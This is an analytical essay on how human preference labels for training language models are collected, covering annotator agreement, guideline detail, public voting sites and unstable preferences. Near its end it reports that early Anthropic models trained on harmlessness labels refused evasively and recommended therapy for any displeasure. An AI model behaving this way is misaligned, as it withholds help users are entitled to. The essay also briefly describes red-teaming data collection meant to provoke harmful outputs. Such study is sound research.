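Peer review can help teach annotators. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often gave detailed comments on a finished task, and the first could respond. An annotator who had struggled with a hard passage could explain why, which would not be possible with only an agreement score.

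When Anthropic's researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons, they agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. They call this poor compared with the figures from OpenAI's projects. They also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted annotators' choices several percentage points less accurately on those comparisons than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This can happen because a model trained on many people's labels averages out some of their individual errors, as a vote among three annotators does.

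The table gives the agreement rates between researchers and annotators. It also gives kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, because the 2019 project offered a choice among four texts instead of two. The kappas assume that random choices would be spread evenly.

| Project and task | Agreement between researcher and annotator | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
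| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from one early model | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, estimate for all training data | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Bai and colleagues, open-ended dialogue | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The rise from 0.17 to around 0.5 on Reddit summaries is the best evidence in these projects that close training helps. Training may not explain the whole rise, because the researchers also changed the instructions, the annotators and the models that wrote the summaries. Anthropic's figure is about as low as OpenAI's in 2019, but the dialogue task was broader and the researchers had not trained annotators to share their view.

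Bai and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained a good assistant without sophisticated quality controls. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model that exploits its annotators' habits will also do well when similar people assess it.

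### Choosing people who already agree

If a developer hires only annotators who agree with its researchers, high agreement between the two groups is to be expected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that InstructGPT's annotators were screened for such agreement when it reports the model's 72.6% agreement rate. High rates may therefore reflect careful hiring more than clear instructions or good labels.

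Luck on the test causes part of this problem. Suppose a test has 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, and a candidate would agree with the researchers on 70% of pairs in the long run. That candidate has about a 42% chance of passing. Passing requires a score of at least 75%, but the candidate will agree with the researchers on only about 70% of pairs at work. Developers can avoid overestimating agreement by measuring it again on new pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they labeled some of the later comparisons themselves.

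Even with new pairs, the test still rejects careful people whose priorities differ from the researchers'. That may be what a developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues aimed for summaries that were good by their own judgment, and hired annotators because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Their annotators were standing in for them, so agreement with the researchers is the right measure of the annotators' work, however that agreement came about.

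The reply is sound as long as the developer claims no more than that. High agreement with researchers doesn't show that users would make the same choices, and whether researchers should set the standard is a separate issue. A developer who wants evidence about other people has to ask some who did not pass the test. Ouyang and colleagues did this, and their unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. That is reassuring about the overall improvement, but the two models differed enough in quality that people with rather different standards could still agree on which was better.

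The team also divided its screened annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop means the models had not merely learned the quirks of particular people. The result is weaker evidence that they would predict the wider public's choices, because all five groups had passed the same test.

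### Larger teams and expert annotators

The fullest accounts of selection and training are still those from 2019 to 2022, when teams were small, because recent projects have published so little. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference had 6,400 annotators, far too many for video calls with researchers, but a shared pool of questions would still be practical at that scale. If annotators at both of NVIDIA's contractors had rated some of the same English pairs, Wang and colleagues could have checked whether both groups used "slightly better" in the same way.

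Some projects avoid the gap between annotators and experts by having experts do the labeling, as Sencar and colleagues did with their seven scholars. Experts still have to be calibrated against one another. The summarization researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, even though they had designed the task. Agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed, but few developers could pay experts to discuss tens of thousands of comparisons.

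## Why do some developers give annotators few rules?

People can often tell which of two answers is better without knowing exactly why. Someone who has told a chatbot about a bad week sees at once which reply is kinder, but would struggle to write instructions that would lead a stranger to the same choice. Bai and colleagues relied on such judgments in Anthropic's 2022 project. They expected human feedback to outperform other methods most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize and automate. They therefore wanted the task to be as familiar as possible and chose conversation, which also covers almost anything a person can do with text.

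The researchers also gave few rules because the project was meant to test training techniques, not to settle what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They mostly let annotators interpret the words as they saw fit. A company that is responsible for a product's behavior can't so easily leave their meaning to annotators.

### Many labels or clean labels

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset that researchers had checked and filtered more intensively. Suppose people prefer response A 60% of the time, but annotators click the wrong button at random in 20% of comparisons. A then wins only 56% of the recorded choices. Its lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to six, so a developer needs nearly three times as many labels to measure it with the same relative precision. With 10% random errors, the developer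 needs about 1.6 times as many. Buying more unchecked labels is therefore cheaper if careful checking would more than triple the cost of a label.

The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes, since extra labels then only measure a shared habit more precisely.

Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, but it didn't build the smaller, heavily checked dataset that would have tested the hope. There is some evidence that the labels reflected what Anthropic intended. A reward model trained on them chose the better response in 86% of test pairs that Anthropic researchers had written earlier, while people in another company's study averaged 75% on the same pairs. In its three most confident mistakes, the model rated a misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance, as with the election pair. These mistakes look more like a shared habit than random error,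 though unfamiliarity with human-written responses may also explain them.

The crowd was also small, with about 20 people producing most of the data. None of the 28 regular annotators who answered a demographic survey was 55 or older. The researchers had tried a broader, international pool on Mechanical Turk but judged its work considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. The variety they wanted therefore had to come mainly from the conversations.

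Annotators wrote half of every conversation, which helps explain why Anthropic chose them for their writing. A dull writer would write dull requests and get dull replies to compare, however good their judgment. Researchers could also assess writing quickly, whereas to check labels they had to repeat the comparisons. Researchers later found 63% agreement with their annotators, but this doesn't refute the guess that good writers judge well, because Anthropic had not selected people for thinking like its researchers.

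### What Anthropic's annotators could read

Anthropic gave its annotators fewer rules than some other developers did, but it still gave them written instructions. Basic instructions appeared in a pop-up window when annotators first opened the interface, and they could return to them at any time. For the helpfulness task, the researchers also linked to a page of more detailed instructions. The excerpts that Bai and colleagues reprint fill about a page, as does the published part of OpenAI's InstructGPT guideline.

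Annotators were to judge whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later. The assistant was supposed to help as a friend or an expert would, and the right kind of help depended on the conversation. A person describing a painful situation might need empathy, while a person with a practical question would want a concise answer.

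The page also listed behaviors that annotators should not reward. The assistant should not invent facts, websites or statistics (annotators were to check specific claims), or pretend to be a person who could look something up or ask a colleague. It should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. If two responses were equally good or bad, annotators were to press a button near the middle of the scale. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, so annotators could use this button to drop a pair they had no real view on.

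In one worked example, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. One response calls the pets cute and asks for a description, which Anthropic's researchers thought friendly but beside the point. Another cites a made-up statistic and recommends feeding the animals right next to each other at every meal. A third recommends a slow, controlled introduction, but credits the advice to "my son Cody", who lives on the family farm with three cats and two dogs. The response that the researchers approved recommends the same kind of introduction and differs mainly in not claiming that the assistant has a son. Annotators learn from the example to reject sound advice that comes with a lie about its source.

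The other worked example concerns the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The researchers called a response quoting $317 for October 8 "terrible" because the assistant had no access to prices or even to today's date. They called another response great. In it, the assistant admits that it can't see current prices, recommends a search engine, and guesses a few hundred dollars because the trip is roughly two thousand miles. The cities are a little over 700 miles apart, so the researchers had approved the kind of invented figure they were warning annotators about. This suggests that even readers who are looking for invented figures can easily miss a plausible one.

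OpenAI ranked its criteria and spelled out exceptions, while Anthropic described good and bad responses and asked for overall judgment. Anthropic's only firm rule was against false statements. Its annotators had little guidance for choosing between a thorough answer and a brief one beyond the user's apparent needs.

Researchers gave the roughly 30 regular annotators further guidance in the project's Slack channel, including a list of things to try that they sent partway through the project. Annotators could ask for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or demand a very short or very thorough answer and reward the model for complying. They could ask whether the model had a family and encourage it to admit to being an AI, or request help with something that only looked bad, such as turning an angry, profane email into a friendly one. These suggestions shaped what annotators asked and what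 they rewarded. Anyone could ignore them or skip the linked page, so the labels mix annotators' own intuitions with Anthropic's advice in unknown proportions.

### Voting without a guideline

Public voting sites come closer to having no instructions. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. Nobody trains the voters or tells them what "better" means. The site uses the votes to rank models.

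The French government has run a similar site, Compar:IA, since October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 French-language votes from it in which one of the two answers won. (Zilinskas works at Compar:IA.) They extended the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for presentation, following a method that researchers had applied to LMArena:

log odds that A wins = r(A) - r(B) + γ₁ × (difference in bold text) + γ₂ × (difference in length) + ...

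Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, after accounting for the other features and for which models wrote the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into 52.6% to 47.4%. For equally large differences in length and variety of vocabulary, the odds were 8.3% and 16.8% higher. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.

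These effects are modest. But if a reward model learned the preference for bold text exactly, ideal training on it with a weak penalty on drift (β = 0.1) would raise 52.6% to about 74%.

Voters may reward bold text because it catches the eye, or because stronger models organize their answers better and use bold to do it. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1% after a longer conversation, while the figure for vocabulary barely changed. The drop would fit a first impression that fades as people read more, but users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from the rest.

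Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The adjusted ranking didn't match independent tests of ability detectably better, though one might expect it to if voters' taste for formatting were mainly a bias. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks that shared enough models with Compar:IA, but none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

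Raw figures can make the effect of length look much larger. In a smaller arena, *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but that figure includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany length, such as better models writing longer answers. In the adjusted analysis, list items and bold text counted for more than length.

*compar:IA* (2026), which presents the French site and its data, notes that some voters may not read both answers and that a slow reply may put people off regardless of its content. Both are part of how people use chatbots, so a developer who wants to predict what users will like may want the votes as they are. The votes are much less useful for finding out which answer is right.

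In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by language models, annotators had detailed criteria and had to justify every preference. The winning response was longer in only 51% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the criteria kept annotators from favoring longer responses, because the responses were short and the median difference in length was only three tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

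### Do annotators have an intuition to report?

Anthropic's researchers and the operators of voting sites assume that people have a preference and only need a chance to express it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often lack one on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. In a classic 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question varied almost at random when they were asked again months later. Some may have answered only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

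Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, and only the last is a preference in the full sense. The scores in the table are on a 100-point scale and come from annotators who rated the same response more than once.

| Type | What produces the response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
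| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator is confused or inattentive | A reply that merely repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

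Developers can find out which type they have by checking whether an annotator's answers are consistent. They can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks detects annotators who understand the question differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently. A written definition would address this problem directly, so the problem is a clearer argument against sparse instructions than the other failures are.

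Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored language-model responses, they looked for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They report a rate of 19.9% in their main results but 54.9% in an appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool of pairs, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. They then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, judging 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 had been chosen for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't apply to annotation in general. The labels also depend on the researchers' opinion of what someone could plausibly have a preference about.

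Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) gave annotators almost no instructions for the other dataset, *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They gave one example for each end of the scale (today's weather in Seattle, and how to traffic children across borders) and told people to rate everything else by their own values and judgment.

Ghafouri and colleagues thought three pairs of these requests asked for the same thing in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. No sensible view of harm explains a gap that large. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence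 of inconsistency, because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and a reader could reasonably see some difference between them.

The finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip comes from a different measure. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the ratio of how much each person's ratings varied within a theme to how much they varied within random sets of requests. They called people with a high ratio inconsistent. The more consistent half of the people rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. To test the effect on labels, they repeatedly drew five people at random and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful.

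According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent annotators would therefore change about 11% of verdicts. The two counts together make 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure, though the paper doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline requests, aiming for 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Verdicts on such requests change easily, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary ones.

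The measure is also questionable because requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. One request in the dataset asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about its students. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the second as more harmful elsewhere in their paper. Yet an annotator who rates it higher adds to the variation within the theme, and so may look less consistent than one who rates both the same. Some people in the "inconsistent" half may therefore have been drawing finer distinctions.

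### The case for asking anyway

Supporters of sparse instructions can accept much of this. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. Their evidence comes from numerical scores, which are harder to give consistently than a choice between two responses. A person who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude one every time.

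Anthropic's setup also avoided some of the conditions in which people make up opinions. Annotators in the helpfulness task judged answers to their own questions, so they often had some idea of what they wanted. By contrast, Li and colleagues' participants judged the harm in requests they would probably never make.

An unstable preference can still be informative. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry formula already treats choices as probabilistic. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can reasonably train on such data if the variation comes from people weighing real considerations differently, rather than from the wording or the order of the responses.

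A guideline can get an annotator who has no view to give the same answer every time, but the answer will be the developer's. Some developers want that. For those who want to know what people think, the guideline would hide the annotator's lack of a view, because the labels would look consistent whether or not anyone held the opinions they recorded.

Developers who give few rules can't check labels against a guideline, but they can show annotators the same item twice and see whether their answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5-8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They have not yet shown that using the results to filter or weight labels produces a better reward model.

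## Do more detailed guidelines make annotators agree more?

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment on hate speech, in which a detailed guideline raised agreement a great deal. Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions:

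- **Personal opinion.** The researchers asked annotators whether they personally felt the post was hateful, and told them to disregard what other people might think.
- **Brief definition.** The researchers asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A single sentence defined this as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.
- **Detailed criteria.** The researchers asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, told annotators to set aside their own feelings, and linked to a full guideline.

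| Instructions | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed criteria increased agreement by far more than chance would explain. Annotators given only the brief definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions, and disagreements within both groups tended to be about the same tweets. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who get only a short definition fall back on their own views.

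The experiment probably overstates how much detailed guidelines would improve agreement on ordinary posts. An earlier set of three annotators had split two to one on each of the 200 tweets, so there was a lot of disagreement to remove. The group with detailed criteria was also the only one told to set aside their feelings, and some of the gain may come from that instruction.

Röttger and colleagues don't report how each group's labels split between hateful and not hateful, but the table allows a rough estimate. If the agreement rates are averages over pairs of annotators, the less common label made up about 20% of the labels in the groups with opinions and brief definitions, and about 17% in the group with detailed criteria. It isn't clear from the figures which label that was. The earlier annotators' majority verdicts had split the tweets evenly, so at least about a third of the labels given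 under the detailed criteria must have contradicted those verdicts. The earlier majorities were narrow, and their verdicts may well have been wrong. Still, annotators in one group can agree with each other 94% of the time and often disagree with another group that judged the same posts.

Comparing responses is also a different task from checking a tweet against a definition, which involves only one question. An annotator comparing two answers about a fever has to weigh accuracy, usefulness, tone and length against one another.

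### Why developers' agreement rates can't settle it

Comparing developers who wrote long guidelines with developers who wrote short ones doesn't show whether detail increases agreement. InstructGPT's guidelines were long, and its annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic's were short, and its researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63%. The two figures measure different kinds of agreement, and the prompts, responses and people differed too. In the summarization project, the type of pair alone changed agreement between researchers by about 15 percentage points.

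The rules for ties and for counting agreement matter just as much. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had annotators choose between two responses or answer "no preference". Two annotators gave the same answer for 59% of response pairs. The rate rises to 81% if a pair also counts as agreement whenever either annotator had no preference, and to 93% after the researchers drop the pairs with the largest disagreements. A developer could report any of these figures for the same annotators and the same guideline.

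Annotators who all have the option to declare a tie use it at very different rates. In a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators never declared a tie, while one did in about 26% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group's overall ranking.

### Experiments that change the task

Controlled studies on model responses have mostly varied the task or the interface and kept the guideline the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether comparisons produce better data than ratings, as developers often assume. They used 720 response pairs from Anthropic's public data, half from the helpfulness task and half from the harmlessness task. Their annotators, 33 people on a graduate computer science course, rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses in each pair. The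 instructions were deliberately generic. Annotators judged "quality" and could interpret the word as they liked.

Agreement between annotators hardly depended on the format. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from ratings, two annotators agreed on 54% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.38, compared with 59% and 0.40 for direct comparisons. But an annotator's ratings and direct choice gave the same preference for only 60% of pairs, so changing the format altered the answer about as often as changing the annotator did. The pairs that annotators disagreed about most also differed between formats, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the amount of disagreement about a pair in one format and in the other.

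So annotators may disagree about a pair that isn't hard to judge, and two procedures with similar agreement rates may measure different things. The result may not hold for every task. In the study of aesthetic judgments, experts agreed somewhat more when they compared two items than when they scored them one at a time, partly because they used the scale differently. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

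A new interface can lower agreement simply because annotators aren't used to it. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a new interface with six trained annotators at Google. The annotators had been picking the best of five summaries, and the new interface let them rank as many of the top summaries as they wished and click a word to highlight it everywhere it appeared. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, but the annotators had used the old interface for six months, and ranking several summaries is harder than picking one. Kappa rose to 0.52 on the last 100 items.

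A developer who replaces a guideline mid-project faces the same difficulty. If agreement drops, the new guideline may be worse or merely unfamiliar. Asking the annotators may not help much. All six annotators in Gooding and colleagues' study said that the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, and the researchers suspect that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's survey, in which all 19 respondents agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do.

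A brief search found no experiment that gave randomly chosen groups the same response pairs and varied only how detailed the guideline was, though one may exist. The closest study is *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the freelancing company Upwork reworded instructions while trying to keep the meaning the same. Ten experienced freelancers scored responses under several of these wordings, covering 650 items with at least three people per item. The scores stayed fairly consistent, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.80 on two versions of the measure, and the researchers put the loss from rewording at about 0.07.

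People can therefore score responses reasonably consistently when the instructions are reworded. Language models acting as judges were much less consistent. Repeated runs of the same model with fixed instructions had a kappa of 0.89, but paraphrasing the instructions lowered it to 0.24 by one of the paper's averages and 0.40 by another. The models were more consistent when judging whether an answer was correct or supported by evidence than when judging whether it was interesting or good. That fits the idea that concrete criteria make judgments more stable, but the judges with concrete criteria also had easier questions.

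### What annotators disagree about

Whether a guideline can help depends on why people disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers model disagreement, distinguishes causes in the data (such as an ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions or a poor interface) and the annotators (such as their preferences or mistakes). Clearer instructions mainly address causes in the task, though they can also cover how to handle an ambiguous request.

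In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets of model responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair directly. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two responses' ratings as a preference. They called preferences diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

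The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list the causes. Three researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
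| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

Annotators may disagree about how long an answer to a casual question should be, and a guideline could settle that. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response spent 356 words on style, personal taste and other considerations, and the other took 53 words. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. A guideline could settle this case too, probably with one sentence about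 playing a role instead of describing it. A guideline would help much less when two responses give a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" and annotators like different poems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not from annotators' errors. They may be right, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length will look like the cause even when an annotator clicked at random. The researchers' classifications also matched only moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), although they had written the categories themselves.

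### How often people agree with themselves

Some of these tastes may be temporary, which developers can check by repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two responses to a request from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both, but only one used personal information about the user. Participants were told to give an overall preference, and the instructions didn't present more personalization as desirable.

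Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of these comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. When they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, and the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points even if all 75 comparisons were independent.

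Differences between people can't explain these reversals, because each person was judging responses to their own request. Some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as having solved their problem in the meantime. Others may have had only a weak preference. Either way, these reversals limit how much agreement a developer can expect between people.

The limit has a simple form. Suppose that on any given occasion one annotator chooses response A with probability p and another chooses it with probability q. If their choices vary independently, then

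average self-agreement - agreement with each other = (p - q)²

Two people can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves, because the difference is (p − q)², which can't be negative. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the first annotator would repeat a choice 82% of the time and the second 52%, for an average of 67%. They would agree with each other 58% of the time, which is nine points lower (0.3²).

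If other people had judged the same 75 comparisons with the same instructions and changed their own answers as often, they could not have agreed much more than 68% of the time. This ceiling depends on the pairs and the instructions, so InstructGPT's 73% doesn't contradict it. A guideline can raise agreement by bringing people's probabilities closer together or by making each person more consistent. Röttger and colleagues did not measure how often annotators repeated their own labels, so their experiment can't show which of these the detailed criteria did. If the formula applies to their annotators, the 94% agreement between people with the detailed criteria means they would have repeated at least 94% of their own labels on average, but they might have been just as consistent without the criteria.

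### When more detail leaves more to decide

A long list of criteria can leave annotators with harder decisions than a short one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges, who must apply general principles to unforeseen cases. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and annotators should favor responses that are accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce anxiety. A reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumors may be accurate but is likely to frighten the user, while one promising that a doctor will quickly make them feel better is soothing but may not be true. Annotators who accept all three principles can still choose different replies if they rank the principles differently.

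Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons by what the principles imply. There is consensus when every relevant principle favors the same response, conflict when principles favor different responses, and indifference when no principle clearly matters. In cases of conflict or indifference, annotators have to use their discretion.

For a simplified calculation of how the balance changes as a guideline gains principles, suppose each principle has a 20% chance of being relevant to a given pair of responses, is equally likely to favor either one, and is independent of the other principles.

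| Number of unranked principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 43% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 48% | 41% |
| 20 | 1% | 22% | 77% |

Each added principle, up to the sixth, increases the share of pairs with a clear answer. After that, new principles create more conflicts than they resolve. Conflicts would grow more slowly in practice because real principles overlap: a good response tends to be good in several ways. The developer can also resolve conflicts by ranking the principles, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and by giving examples of exceptions.

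Buyl and colleagues applied a list of principles to two existing safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), they found that in a large part of such data the principles conflict or favor neither response, and that annotators disagree even when the principles all favor one response. Buyl and colleagues call choices against such a consensus arbitrary, while the later paper describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles. Both descriptions seem a little unfair to Anthropic's annotators, who had worked from brief instructions and their own judgment and so may have cared about something missing from a list written afterwards.

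The comparison with judges also suggests why annotators' discretion is hard to control. Judges usually give written reasons, which other courts can review and build on, while annotators usually record only their choice. If one annotator puts accuracy above reassurance and another does the opposite, the developer can see that they disagree but not why, and so can't tell which rule to add.

Worked examples help with conflicts, but they can also bias annotators. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases in language-understanding benchmarks to the instructions, because annotators copied patterns in the examples they were given. Those annotators were producing material for the benchmarks, but annotators who compare responses could easily pick up accidental patterns too. If the approved response is the shorter one in eight of ten examples, some annotators may learn to favor short responses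 even though the guideline never mentions length, and their agreement would probably rise as a result.

### Agreement without accuracy

A rule can make annotators agree more often while making their judgments less accurate. Suppose one response in each of 100 pairs serves the user better, and annotators working without the rule each pick it 75% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them will agree on 62.5% of pairs on average (0.75² + 0.25²).

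The developer then tells annotators to prefer the shorter answer. They identify it 95% of the time, so agreement rises to 90.5%. But the shorter answer is better in only 55 of the 100 pairs, so the labels are now right just 54.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05).

| | Free judgment | "Prefer the shorter answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.81 |
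| Single labels that pick the better response | 75% | 54.5% |
| Majority votes of three that pick the better response | 84% | 55% |

A developer who looked only at kappa would think the rule worked very well. Majority voting among annotators would barely help, because the rule leads them all to make the same mistake. In this example, the rule would improve individual labels only if the shorter answer were better in more than about 78% of pairs.

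Even a harmless rule can inflate agreement. Suppose 30 of another 100 pairs are true ties, and annotators toss a coin for each. If the developer tells them to choose the shorter answer in these cases only, overall agreement rises by about 12 points. The labels are no more accurate, since neither answer was better, but the data now contain a preference for brevity that the annotators didn't have.

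An agreement rate also can't show whether annotators applied the guideline. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, tested this with four people who judged whether sentences in news articles were subjective or objective. Two of them labeled 200 sentences directly, using a list of 12 guidelines. The other two only recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers worked out the label from that.

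The two annotators who recorded guidelines agreed much more on labels (0.46 for the first 100 sentences and 0.58 for the second 100, on a scale like kappa's) than on guidelines (0.29 and 0.39). They often chose the same label but recorded different guidelines for it. The two who labeled directly agreed slightly more on labels (0.54 and 0.62), but told the researchers that they relied more and more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed the guidelines by then, but there is no way to confirm this from their labels.

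Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and labeling news sentences is simpler than comparing responses. But the method would suit preference data. An annotator could record that a response won because it was accurate or because it was shorter, and the developer could then check whether that was the intended reason. The main obstacle is time. Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for labels alone, so a developer might ask for reasons on only a sample of comparisons.

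## How did asking about harm produce assistants that avoid answering?

Annotators can judge correctly and agree with one another, and their labels can still train an assistant not to answer. This happened early in Anthropic's 2022 project, when many of the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. Bai and colleagues describe models that recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

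The final model still showed traces of the habit. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, it replied that it was sorry, but it was an automated assistant and couldn't provide that information. LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, had answered the same question by telling the user not to poison her and asking what the problem was. Neither model gave instructions, but the Anthropic model's reply was evasive. An evasive reply is a stock refusal or deflection that neither helps nor explains why help is withheld.

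### A task designed to draw out harm

Anthropic collected its harmlessness labels through red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into behaving badly. The instructions were titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Annotators could ask for help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or try to get the model to use toxic language. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two responses and continued the conversation from it.

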